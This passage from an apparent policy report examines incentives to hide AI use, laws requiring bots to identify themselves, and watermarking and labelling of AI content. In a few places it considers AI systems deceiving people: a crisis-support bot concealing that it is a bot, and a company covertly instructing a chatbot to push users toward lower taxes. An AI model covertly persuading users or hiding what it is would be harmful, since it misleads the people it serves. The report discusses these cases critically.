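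The disclosure rule always reduces the amount of AI content that passes as human. Because it discourages the use of AI, it improves average quality when AI's work is worse than people's and can lower it when AI's work is better.

### Why silence doesn't give people away

A famous argument in economics, made by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in separate 1981 papers, predicts that firms will disclose voluntarily. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) summarises it as a worst-case inference, in which rational customers assume the worst about a firm that stays silent, so the firm is better off disclosing.

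Suppose used cars vary in quality from 0 to 100 and each seller can prove their car's quality with a free inspection report. If buyers value every car without a report at the average of 50, sellers with cars above 50 will show their reports. The cars without reports now average 25, so sellers with cars above 25 show theirs too. This continues until only the worst cars have no report, and buyers know it. Economists call this unraveling.

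If the argument held for AI, people who had used none would say so, then people who had used only a little, and so on, until silence meant that AI had done everything. That hasn't happened, because several of the argument's conditions aren't met.

Voluntary disclosure depends most on buyers drawing conclusions from a seller's silence. The owner of the best car shows a report on its condition because without one the car would sell for only an average price. But readers mostly assume that unlabelled writing is human, so a writer who used no AI gains nothing by saying so. Human writers therefore don't start the disclosures that would make silence a sign of AI use.

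Complete unraveling also requires claims that are easy to check, but anyone can type "no AI". Disclosure must be free too. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) analyses a market where it isn't, and proves that complete unraveling is no longer a plausible prediction if there is also an outcome in which some people disclose and others stay silent. Complete unraveling relies on buyers assuming the worst about anyone silent, and they have no good reason to do so when silence might just mean that disclosure was expensive. Disclosing AI use carries an unusual penalty of this kind, because the admission can itself lower trust, even when the audience already knew about the AI.

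Finally, everyone has to agree on which uses of AI are worth hiding, but people rank those uses differently. The freelancers saw drafting emails as a minor use, while clients saw it as a major one if the email went to a customer. Clients all considered idea generation major, but many workers called it minor when they used AI for early brainstorming.

Unraveling could still begin if audiences became more suspicious. In Zhu and Molnar's email experiment, doubt about whether the sender had used AI led to about a fifth of the full penalty. If viewers applied the same partial penalty to unlabelled videos, the $100 video would earn $96 without a label and still $80 with one, and the threshold would fall from 33% to 29%. Leaving off the label would stop paying only when viewers valued unlabelled videos no more than labelled ones, and by then honest human creators would face the full penalty too.

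### Who pays

For now, creators who are honest about using AI earn less for the same work than those who conceal it. Suppose ten creators make the same $100 video with the same AI help, and three of them disclose it. If the chance of detection is 10%, those three earn $80 each and the other seven earn $94 on average.

The model also predicts who those three will be. At any given chance of detection, creators disclose if their f is high enough and conceal otherwise. Disclosures will therefore come mostly from people whose audiences don't much mind AI, such as the software engineers in earlier experiments, who hardly penalised each other for using it.

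Scientists' disclosures partly fit this. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, analysed 13,867 statements in papers from two computer science conferences, ICLR and EMNLP. At ICLR, 96.5% of the statements mentioned polishing text, while 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data, the use that researchers in their survey thought most needed disclosure. Part of that gap must arise because more people polish text with AI than generate data with it. In economics, by contrast, about four in five of the disclosures that Fourie could classify reported help with code, data or analysis, and the rest mostly concerned writing alone.

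Newcomers may have the strongest reason to hide their use of AI. Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026), in *The Fabricated Front*, point out that AI helps less experienced workers most, and that managers are already scrutinising what those workers can do unaided. They used an AI model to classify 1,250 interviews about AI at work. Where AI could hide what a worker didn't know, workers let it do so in 93% of cases. Uncertainty also prompts colleagues to explain things, so a beginner who hides it successfully may miss out on being taught.

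Hiding AI use also hurts companies. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) argues that it contributes to "organisational silences", in which colleagues no longer share what they have learned or raise concerns.

### Changing the incentive

The threshold suggests what a remedy has to do: make disclosure cheaper, discovery more likely or discovery more expensive.

A safe harbour, a promise that people who admit to using AI won't suffer for it, makes disclosure less risky. The freelancers in Hwang and colleagues' study said they would disclose more readily to clients whose policies encouraged AI. But clients wanted disclosure most when they discouraged or banned AI, which is when it is most dangerous to the worker. An employer's promise also can't stop colleagues from privately thinking less of someone who discloses. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest a way around this for researchers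 who aren't native English speakers. Disclosing that AI helped with their English may reveal this to reviewers, so conferences could hide those statements until the review is over.

Workplace culture may do more than a formal promise. Atlassian asked 961 American office workers to judge a colleague's email, which some were told AI had helped to write. They were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for an important project if the colleague had disclosed using AI. Participants who said their own team celebrated AI rated AI users as more efficient, and the impression that AI users were lazy almost disappeared among them. Atlassian sells workplace software with AI features. It also didn't assign people to teams at random, so people who like AI may be more likely to work in, or notice, a team that celebrates it.

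Universal disclosure rules remove the option to conceal AI use, at least in principle. He and Bu found that about 70% of leading journals had an AI policy, usually one that required disclosure. Two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy, about the share expected if the policies made no difference. Disclosure was much more common at two computer science conferences, with statements in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR and 40% of those accepted at EMNLP. The conferences asked authors for a statement in the manuscript or a submission checklist, which is harder to overlook than a paragraph in a journal's guidelines. Computer scientists are also probably more relaxed about AI than most academics.

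Van Nuenen and colleagues predict that universal disclosure rules will produce compliant statements while people continue to conceal their use of AI. Mohapatra and Pruthi found one identical disclosure, several paragraphs long, in 95 unrelated ICLR papers. The copies seem to have been included only to comply, though they make up less than 1% of the statements the two researchers collected from the conference. Without a realistic chance of detection, a rule can't make people disclose truthfully.

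Fines and better detection address that problem, but they can hurt innocent people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 authors conceal AI use and a detector catches 80 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 900 honest authors, 45 of the 125 people it accuses will be innocent. At Pangram's false alarm rate of 0.08%, it would wrongly accuse about one. Watermarks could make detection more reliable, though AI developers have been reluctant to use them. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that early disclosure offers some protection, because an author can point to it if a detector later overestimates how much AI did.

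More specific disclosure statements are the easiest remedy to adopt. Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a template in which authors list what they used AI for, which important tasks they did without it, and how they checked its work. The template ends with the authors taking responsibility. Disclosure would be mandatory for tasks such as proposing hypotheses and optional for tidying up prose. Fourie's own paper goes further than most. It credits one AI model with drafting the text, another with editing it and coordinating the revision, and a third with helping to prepare the code.

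Specific statements about AI use can reduce the penalty, but they rarely remove it. In Atlassian's experiment, 43% would recommend a colleague who said that AI had saved them time, and 51% would recommend one who said it had helped them support the team and client. Both did worse than colleagues who didn't mention AI. If a better statement halved the loss on the $100 video from $20 to $10, the threshold would fall from 33% to 18%. Disclosure would then be more profitable than concealment on a platform with a decent detector, but not in email that nobody checks for AI. Task-based rules have a similar weakness, because the uses that readers most want to know about are probably also the ones that bring the largest penalty when disclosed.

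## What do the findings imply for laws that make bots identify themselves?

The experiments support requiring one clear notice at the start of a conversation, at least where people might otherwise take a bot for a person. They offer much less support for repeated reminders. Some laws now in force also require reminders, so it matters what each law is for and which bots it covers.

### What the laws require

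Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2026. It binds the provider, the company that develops a system, not the shop or bank that uses it. The provider must design the system so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Another firm, Covington, says people must be told clearly, and no later than the start of the interaction. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the duty covers voice assistants, companion devices and AI agents but not simple rule-based replies, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The duty does not apply if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they were talking to an AI, an exception that the firm William Fry calls narrow.

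American states have no common rule. The central provision of California's 2019 bot law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941* (Public.Law), applies only to people who use a bot online intending to mislead others about what it is, and to deceive them about the content of its messages, in order to sell something or influence a vote. A prosecutor therefore has to prove several things about that person's intentions. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) sets a lower bar, covering any chatbot used in trade that may lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human.

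California and New York also have laws on companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a notice if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires one whether or not anyone would be misled.

| Law | Who must disclose | When and how often | Main exceptions | Penalty |
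|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers of AI systems that talk directly with people | By the first interaction | Obvious cases; some police systems | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California bot law | People who use bots to deceive others over sales or votes | No set time | Platforms that host the bots | None in the section itself |
| California companion law | Companion operators | No set time for adults; every three hours for known minors | Customer service bots, limited video game bots, simple voice assistants | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
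| New York companion law | Companion operators | At the start, but no more than once a day; then every three hours | Bots for business and other narrow uses | Up to $15,000 a day |
| Maine chatbot law | Anyone using a chatbot to trade with consumers | No set time | Bots that wouldn't mislead a reasonable consumer | Those of the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act |

An operator can have different disclosure duties for the same app in different states. If a companion app plainly presents itself as AI, its operator may never have to give an adult in California a notice, but in New York must give one on every day of use.

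In September 2026 California's governor signed Adam's Law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, although most of its duties start on 1 July (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The law deletes the existing three-hour reminder for known minors and doesn't delay that deletion until July (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*), so California will apparently require no periodic notice for children in the first half of 2027. From July, operators that admit children must repeat the notice periodically during long conversations, in language a child can understand. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion. Default settings will limit a child to one hour per session, so a reminder every three hours would rarely have appeared anyway. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional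 one.

Twelve states have passed companion bot laws, nine of which take effect in 2027 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The exemptions in such laws may matter as much as the wording of the notices. McQue (2026, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*) reports that technology companies are trying to get some of their key products exempted.

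### Enforcement and free speech

There appears to be no public enforcement action or court ruling over any of these notices. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, but Florida is not one of the twelve states with a companion law. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects other plaintiffs to copy the Florida suit.

The closest free-speech cases concern warnings on social media. In November 2026 the trade group NetChoice sued New York over a law that will make platforms show mental health warnings. In *NetChoice Sues New York*, Foster (2026) argues for the group that the state is turning companies into its mouthpieces. A court has already blocked a similar law in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. The federal government could also bring cases. According to the law firm Nelson Mullins, a December 2025 executive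 order created a task force to challenge state AI laws, partly on free-speech grounds.

A law that makes bots identify themselves is easier to defend in court than one that requires a health warning. In *Zauderer* (1985) the US Supreme Court allowed states to make advertisers include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception. "You are not talking to a human" is a fact, whereas a warning about social media's effect on teenagers makes a disputed claim. But the defence also depends partly on the law's aim. If users already know that a companion is AI, a state would struggle to argue that reminding them every three hours prevents deception. A court might also treat the reminder to take a break, which California attaches to its notice for minors, as advice rather than fact.

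### The right not to be deceived

A law may rest on the idea that people are entitled to know whether they are talking to a person. On this view, the law is justified even if no experiment shows that concealment does harm, and even if disclosure reduces sales. Experiments can still show whether people mistake bots for humans when there is no notice, and whether they care.

The findings support these laws. Zhu and Molnar's readers gave almost no thought to AI unless something prompted them, so a bot that doesn't identify itself will often pass as human. Some of Rubin and colleagues' participants chose to wait for a human even though that person would only read their story, so knowing whether they were dealing with a bot would have changed their choice. But if the aim is to keep people from mistaking bots for humans, there is no reason to notify someone who already knows. That aim supports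 the EU's exception for obvious cases better than New York's daily notice.

### Fraud

California's bot law and Maine's statute are mainly meant to prevent commercial deception. The experiments provide little evidence about this because none of them tested a dishonest bot. The sharp drop in sales that Luo and colleagues found would mean that disclosure protected customers only if they were better off not buying, which the experiment didn't measure.

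Fraudsters are the least likely to add a notice. A mandate can still help by giving prosecutors something easier to prove than the fraud, as Maine's wording does. California's bot law does this badly because it requires proof of intent to deceive. Disclosure is also a complete defence under it, so someone can disclose that they are using a bot and then use it to lie about a product without breaking that law. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), which would have widened the law, stalled in committee.

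Requiring bots to identify themselves might even help some frauds. Lu and colleagues found that people prefer AI to human experts for forecasting share prices, so a swindler selling stock tips could gain by calling the adviser an AI.

### Well-judged trust

Another aim is for people to trust a bot about as much as it deserves. The experiments are most relevant to this aim, and they mostly suggest that a notice alone doesn't achieve it. In the sales calls and the money games, people trusted declared machines less even when the machines performed as well as humans or better. Disclosure can also make people too trusting. In Lin and Zhang's study, Chinese readers found false posts more credible when the posts had an AI label.

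A notice could work better if it said how reliable the bot is, for example that it can answer questions about bills but often gets refunds wrong. Even that may not be enough, since players in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' study ignored advice that they would do better if they treated the bot as a human.

Without a notice, though, people also misjudge how much to trust an adviser. Someone who thinks a nurse is answering will assume the adviser has a licence and can lose it. The AI label at least corrects that mistake, even if it causes another.

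### Dependence

New York's lawmakers hoped reminders would stop people from becoming attached to AI companions. State assembly member Alex Bores said in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) that people know a companion is AI but start treating it as human anyway, and that a reminder "interrupts that process".

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, who oppose repeated reminders, also start from the fact that users already know they are talking to a bot. They and Bores therefore disagree about whether interrupting users weakens their attachment, which no trial has tested. The closest evidence weighs against Bores's view, since students in Kleinert and colleagues' study grew closer to a partner they had been told was AI.

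The three-hour rule would miss many attached users even if interruptions worked. Someone who talks to a companion for 90 minutes every evening spends more than 500 hours a year with it and never sees the second notice.

### When the notice does harm

Disclosure also reduces sales, cooperation and comfort, which hurts some of the people the law is meant to protect. A player who defects against a bot that would have cooperated loses real money, and a lonely person gets less comfort from a kind message after learning that a bot wrote it.

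The objection that these benefits rested on a false belief, so nobody had a right to them, is convincing for comfort but less so for the games. Someone who feels better because they think another person now knows about their father's death is consoled by something that never happened. But players who mistook the bot for a human were still right that cooperating would benefit them, and telling them the truth about their partner's identity led them to a worse guess about its behaviour.

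Hiding that a caller is a bot preserves trust only while people don't expect bots to do so. Suppose 20 of every 100 callers are bots, and knowing that a caller is a bot lowers trust by 10 points. If the bots identify themselves, they lose 200 points in total. If they don't, and people learn how common bots are, people may trust every caller 2 points less, because each has a one-in-five chance of being a bot. The total loss is still 200 points, but human callers now lose 160 of them.

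The players in Dvorak and colleagues' study didn't discount in this way, even though they expected others to use ChatGPT secretly, so the harm from concealment might take a long time to appear.

### A crisis-support chat

The case for concealment looks strong when someone texts a crisis service at three in the morning and only an AI is free to answer. People find messages more caring when they think a human wrote them, and someone who leaves after learning the truth may get no help at all. No experiment has measured how many would leave.

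But mistaking a bot for a person is also more dangerous here than in a sales call. A caller who thinks a person is listening may assume that the listener could send help or will check on them tomorrow, and so may not contact a friend. If the caller asks whether anyone is there, the bot must either lie or reveal the truth at a terrible moment. Schilke and Reimann found that having AI use exposed reduces trust more than disclosing it does, though they studied workplaces.

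An AI that identifies itself can keep much of its benefit. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the AI's better replies roughly made up for the negative effect of its label. A sensible design would identify the AI in its first message, say that it can talk now, and offer a human counsellor with an accurate waiting time. If a trial showed that many callers left after the notice and went without help, that would be a serious reason to change the notice, and perhaps to delay it.

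Article 50 would require the notice. The four American laws in the table might not, because a free helpline sells nothing and seeks no votes, and one conversation is unlikely to count as a sustained relationship. Some states have separate laws on mental health chatbots that, according to Tobey and colleagues, restrict bots from posing as licensed professionals.

### What "this is an AI" leaves out

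People who know they are talking to an AI may still not know who runs it, who can read the conversation or what its operator wants from them. Suppose a company secretly instructs its chatbot to argue for lower taxes whenever a user brings up the subject. Users would know they are talking to a chatbot but not that it is trying to change their minds.

These users already know the chatbot is AI, so a notice saying so would add nothing. The company could do this on a large scale and still comply with every law in the table. The AI Act separately bans some manipulative systems, but only those that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be deceived would object to the secrecy even if the chatbot changed few minds.

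Identity and purpose need separate disclosures because neither reveals the other. A human salesperson on commission may hide their purpose without hiding their identity. Labelling messages as AI-made seems to do little to make them less persuasive, since Gallegos and colleagues found no detectable drop in persuasiveness when they labelled political messages. A statement of purpose, such as "this assistant has instructions to argue for lower taxes", may or may not do more, and it would be harder to enforce. An inspector can check an identity notice by opening the app, but would need the operator's instructions to check a claim about purpose.

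### Designing the notice

The evidence better supports giving most adults one notice they can't miss than giving them several. Repeating the notice could help people who overlook the first one, as more than half of readers did with the line under König and colleagues' nutrition texts. But in a conversation, an operator can avoid most of that problem by putting the notice in the bot's first message or spoken greeting. A duty to answer truthfully when asked would help anyone who becomes doubtful later. Washington's companion chatbot law comes close by requiring providers to stop chatbots from expressly claiming to be human.

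Bots should identify themselves before a conversation starts. The bot in Luo and colleagues' study lost fewer sales when it disclosed late, but a late notice doesn't let people decide beforehand whether to listen. The EU's rule, which requires disclosure by the first interaction, fits the evidence better than a later notice would.

Companions and service bots need different rules because their users make different mistakes. Someone who contacts a bank may not know whether a person or a bot is answering, so an identity notice is useful there, along with a way to reach a human. Most companion users already know they are talking to a bot, so rules about the bot's behavior are more promising than additional notices. California has moved in this direction. An early version of its companion bill, described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, required notices for all users at the start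 and every three hours, but legislators narrowed the three-hour rule to known minors. For children, Adam's Law keeps periodic notices and adds limits on session length, flattery and simulated romance, though neither the notices nor the limits have been tested.

Differences between states could supply some of the missing evidence. If a company shows adults a daily notice in New York but not in California, researchers with access to its data could compare how attachment and hours of use changed in the two states after New York's law took effect in November 2025.

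## What do the findings imply for watermarks and content labels?

The findings support putting hidden, machine-readable marks on nearly all AI output and visible labels on a much smaller share of it. Hidden marks do almost no harm to honest creators, but they inform only people who check for them. Anyone who sees a visible label can learn from it, but these labels also bring the disclosure penalty and lead some people to doubt things that are true. Laws in Europe, China and California combine the two in different ways.

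### The rules for content

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum fine is the same as for bots that don't identify themselves.

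Article 50(4) covers visible disclosure and applies to deployers, the organisations and professionals who use an AI system. According to the European Commission, they must disclose deepfakes, which are images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Someone who makes a deepfake for private amusement isn't a deployer, and Article 50 puts no duty on a platform that only hosts it.

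A voluntary code of practice gives companies a standard way to show that they comply with the law. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, with 103 for the section on marking and 219 for the section on labelling. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the marking section but not the labelling section. xAI and the image generator Midjourney appear in neither list, but the law still binds companies that don't sign.

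China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, cover more of the steps between developer and viewer. Developers must add metadata to files, and a visible label where the content could confuse the public. Users must declare AI content when they post it. Platforms must check for the metadata and label the post as AI-generated if they find it. If they find no metadata but the user has declared AI content, they must label the post as possibly AI-generated. If there is no metadata or declaration but the platform detects traces of AI, it must label the post as suspected of being AI-generated.

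California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026 and covers images, video and audio, but not text, from AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Developers of these systems must embed a hidden disclosure, let users add a visible one, and provide a free tool for checking content. A 2025 amendment gave large platforms until January 2027 to begin reading provenance data and showing it to users.

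Platforms also set their own rules. Since 2024 YouTube has told uploaders to disclose realistic altered or synthetic video, but not cartoons, beauty filters or AI help with a script. The notice usually appears in the expanded description, or on the video itself for sensitive subjects such as health and elections. Meta has labelled AI images on Facebook and Instagram since 2024, relying on industry-standard marks and users' own disclosures. Google has put more of its effort into tools for checking whether content is AI-made, which help people who already have doubts. It is building these tools into Search, Gemini and Chrome, according to *OpenAI adds SynthID watermarking and previews a public image verification tool*.

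### One picture, from generator to viewer

Suppose someone makes a picture of a flooded hospital with an image generator and posts it online. Six things have to go right before a stranger who sees it knows it is AI-generated.

Watermark-based labels depend on the generator marking its output. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) checked the documentation, code and output of 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in roughly four in ten. Automatic visible notices on deepfakes were even rarer. The study was done more than a year before the European duty to mark AI output applied, and the largest developers now do better. Google has put its SynthID watermark in more than 100 billion images and videos. OpenAI has attached provenance metadata to its images since 2024 and added SynthID to them in May 2026.

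The mark then has to stay with the content, but metadata can disappear when someone takes a screenshot or a website converts the file. A watermark in the pixels lasts longer but holds less information, so OpenAI uses both, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*. The European code also calls for signatories to use more than one layer of marking. All of these marks can still be lost or removed.

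Next, the platform has to detect the mark and show a label. In 2025 the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-made items on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and only about 30% received a correct label. The *Washington Post* uploaded one AI-made video with provenance metadata to eight platforms that year. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, which it put in the description. Both tests predate the European duty, but that duty falls on developers, so it doesn't directly require platforms to improve their labeling.

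Finally, viewers have to notice the label and understand that "AI-generated" doesn't mean "false". Only about 42% of readers noticed the label in König and colleagues' nutrition study.

The table follows 1,000 people who each see a different AI-made picture. The first rate comes from the audit, the fifth comes from the nutrition study, and the others are invented.

| Step | Assumed rate | Viewers left | Viewers left if 95% of pictures carry a mark |
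|---|---|---|---|
| The generator marks the picture | 40% | 400 | 950 |
| The mark survives | 70% | 280 | 665 |
| The platform detects it | 60% | 168 | 399 |
| The platform shows a label | 60% | 101 | 239 |
| The viewer notices the label | 42% | 42 | 101 |
| The viewer understands it | 50% | 21 | 50 |

A marking law that worked almost perfectly would raise the number of informed viewers from 21 to 50 in 1,000. Even if every step worked 90% of the time, only 53% of viewers would be informed. The invented rates aren't wildly pessimistic, because they imply that 24% of pictures would get a visible label if nearly all were marked, somewhat below Indicator's 30%.

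Because the rates multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the final number. Marking can't improve much beyond 95%, so further gains have to come from the platforms and the design of the label. China's measures and California's amendment both address platforms, but Article 50 mostly doesn't. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge says in *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026), a digest of AI Act news, that developers will have to work with platforms to make the marks visible. Platforms have a reason to delay, because they earn money from engagement and labelled content draws less of it.

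The multiplication also applies the same averages to every picture. Someone who wants people to believe in a flood that never happened will look for a generator that adds no mark, so labels are least likely to appear on the pictures that most need them.

### Marks in text

Text is harder to mark than pictures. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing among several likely next words, normally using a random number. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that its models now make this choice using a secret key and the few preceding words instead. Readers see nothing unusual, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it more often than they would by chance.

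Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) gives the example of a paragraph with eight places where another word would have done as well. Watermarked text matches the key in seven of them and ordinary text in four. If each match in ordinary text is like a coin toss, a human writer would match in seven or more places about 3.5% of the time, which is too often to justify accusing anyone. With 40 such places and 35 matches, the chance of a coincidence falls to about one in 1.4 million. Detection is therefore much more reliable for longer texts, and less reliable for sums or computer code, which leave few words to choose between.

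OpenAI's watermark is also harder to detect in shorter text. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 150-word passages on psychology and 95% of 300-word ones, while aiming to flag no more than 1% of unmarked text. The code's drafters and the main developers settled on a threshold of about 150 words. Many thank-you notes, apologies and social media posts are shorter than that, so watermarking will often miss the personal messages in which Zhu and Molnar found the largest penalties.

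Each developer also has its own key. Claude's detector can't tell whether ChatGPT wrote something, so a fact-checker would have to try one detector after another. If ten detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human text, and their errors were independent, at least one would flag a human-written article nearly 10% of the time. A study for the European Commission (2026) lists interoperability, a unified way of detecting marks from any provider, among its requirements. No such system is in general use for text.

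### How it was made and whether it misleads

A stranger who saw a label on the hospital picture would know that no camera took it, but not whether the hospital had flooded. A local newspaper might use an AI illustration for an accurate report of the flood, while a hoaxer might use a real photograph of a flood from ten years earlier. That photograph could even carry valid provenance metadata, since a camera took it.

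Wittenberg and colleagues call these two approaches process-based and harm-based labelling. Suppose a platform carries 1,000 posts about the flood, in these invented numbers.

| | Misleading | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made picture | 20 | 80 |
| Photograph | 60 | 840 |

A perfect process label would appear on 100 posts, 80 of them honest, and would miss 60 of the 80 misleading posts. A perfect warning about misleading content would appear on those 80 misleading posts and no others, but no software can reliably identify them. If fact-checkers had time to examine only 50 posts before interest in the flood died down, they would miss at least 30 of the misleading ones.

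Process labels and warnings therefore suit different jobs. Software can apply process labels to billions of files because a mark can record how a file was made. A warning requires someone to judge a claim, which is slow and open to dispute, and in the United States it is harder for a government to require. A correct warning does more good, since warnings lowered belief more than a plain "AI-generated" label in one of Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, but a mistaken one accuses an honest person of lying.

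Lawmakers often justify process labels as a way to reduce deception, but in most experiments these labels also lowered belief in accurate claims, and in one Chinese experiment they raised belief in rumours. A government that mainly wants to reduce false beliefs would do better to pay for fact-checking and let fact-checkers use hidden marks as evidence. Process labels are easier to defend on the grounds that viewers have a right to know how something was made, in which case it makes sense to word them so that they don't imply the content is false.

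### How much AI use should trigger a label

A rule that treats a spelling correction and a fabricated photograph alike would extend the penalty to people who have done nothing their readers object to. The AI Act avoids part of this problem. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, it exempts systems that help with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) gives spelling and grammar correction as examples.

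The exemption for reviewed text fits the evidence quite well. Altay and Gilardi found that readers assume nobody supervised the AI, and that assumption will usually be right if publishers have to label only text that nobody reviewed. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg says that the review has to be genuine and documented, and that the person with editorial control must hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication.

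The drawback is that readers will learn about very little of the AI use in their newspapers. Most of the articles that Russell and colleagues' detector flagged would presumably need no label in Europe if an editor had read them properly. The law therefore gives readers much less disclosure than most of them say they want, but it also spares careful newsrooms the penalty those same readers would impose for disclosing AI use.

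Hidden marks can't record these distinctions. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark can't separate text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. If a Portuguese novelist uses Claude to translate an essay, Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries the watermark even though the ideas are the novelist's. A platform that automatically labeled all text with a detected watermark "AI-generated" would mislabel that essay. The wrong label could do more damage than a correct one, since Kim and colleagues found a larger penalty when a person had written the article.

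Meta ran into this problem in 2024, when photographers complained that it had put a "Made with AI" label on real photographs they had merely retouched with software. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" and later moved the notice for edited pictures into a menu. The new wording doesn't imply that AI made the whole picture, but it also gives viewers less information.

Detection errors add to the number of wrong labels. Suppose a platform checks a million posts of 150 words, 50,000 of them written by AI and all of those watermarked. A detector with OpenAI's rates for psychology texts would correctly flag 40,000 AI posts and wrongly flag 9,500 human posts, so nearly one label in five would be wrong. A platform could set a stricter threshold, which would miss more AI text but wrongly flag fewer human posts. That seems the better trade-off when the label is public. The platform should also let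 people contest a label and accept drafts or camera records as evidence.

### Why developers hesitated

Developers held back from marking text mainly because their customers might not want it. In August 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won't watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's text watermark and detector had been ready for about a year, but the company was divided over releasing them. Some users had told OpenAI they would use ChatGPT less if it marked their text.

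A developer that watermarks its text when its rivals don't will lose customers who want to hide their AI use, and the public gains little because those customers still use AI elsewhere. A rule requiring every developer to watermark removes most of that disadvantage. Google went first and began watermarking Gemini's text in 2024. This apparently didn't drive users away, though probably few of them knew about it.

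The European duty changed what other companies did, to different degrees. Anthropic marks text from its supported Claude models worldwide, because it has no durable way to restrict the watermark to one region. TechRadar's *'New models will mark AI-generated content from day one'* covered Anthropic's announcement, and its web headline quoted a prediction that Claude would start "hemorrhaging customers". OpenAI announced its own text watermark in October 2026. The company is turning it on by default only for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, but business customers elsewhere can choose it when they build on OpenAI's models. The same product may therefore watermark a student's essay in Dublin but not in Ohio.

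OpenAI gives reasons other than keeping customers for its approach to text watermarking. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), it calls the technology early and significantly limited, and its own detection figures support this. But a commercially cautious company would also do only what the law requires, and only where the law requires it. OpenAI has been much more willing to mark pictures and audio, and it lets anyone check them for marks. This may be partly because marks on pictures are more reliable, and partly because fewer customers depend on passing off a picture as their own work.

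### A hidden mark or a visible label

Hidden marks alone don't tell most people that content is AI-made. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls this "Machine-Only Transparency" and gives the example of a friend who receives a marked picture in a group chat and learns nothing from the mark. The problem is clearest for text, because companies restrict access to their detectors. OpenAI gives its text detector only to researchers and expert organisations it has approved. Anthropic gives its own to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and educational organisations, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, so someone who wonders whether a landlord's email came from Claude can't use it to check.

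Putting a visible label on everything made with AI would inform more people, though fewer than supporters might hope. Everyone who complied would also face the disclosure penalty, including illustrators and the advertiser who loses nearly a third of their clicks. People who removed the mark or never had one would avoid the penalty and gain credibility because other people's work was labeled. Meta's Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, warns that too many labels could overwhelm people. Meta would benefit from having to show fewer labels, but the warning is reasonable because people already miss a lot of notices.

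With hidden marks, the people who lose others' trust are those whose AI use comes to light. The loss may be larger for each of them, because exposure lowers trust more than admission does. Some won't have meant to hide anything. A worker who asked Claude to translate a report may not know that the text carries a watermark, and an employer with access to the detector could take the watermark as proof that the worker didn't write the report. Anthropic's watermark doesn't identify who asked for a text, and it can't prove misconduct by itself.

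Investigators gain the most from hidden marks. Suppose a journalist thinks there is a 50% chance that the hospital picture came from AI. Finding a mark makes that nearly certain, but how much the journalist learns from finding no mark depends on how common marking is. With the rates in the table, 28% of AI pictures still carry a mark when they reach the journalist, so finding none lowers the chance of AI only to 42%. If 95% of AI pictures start with a mark, two-thirds still have one, and finding none lowers the chance to 25%. That is still far too high for a newspaper to print "this photograph is real".

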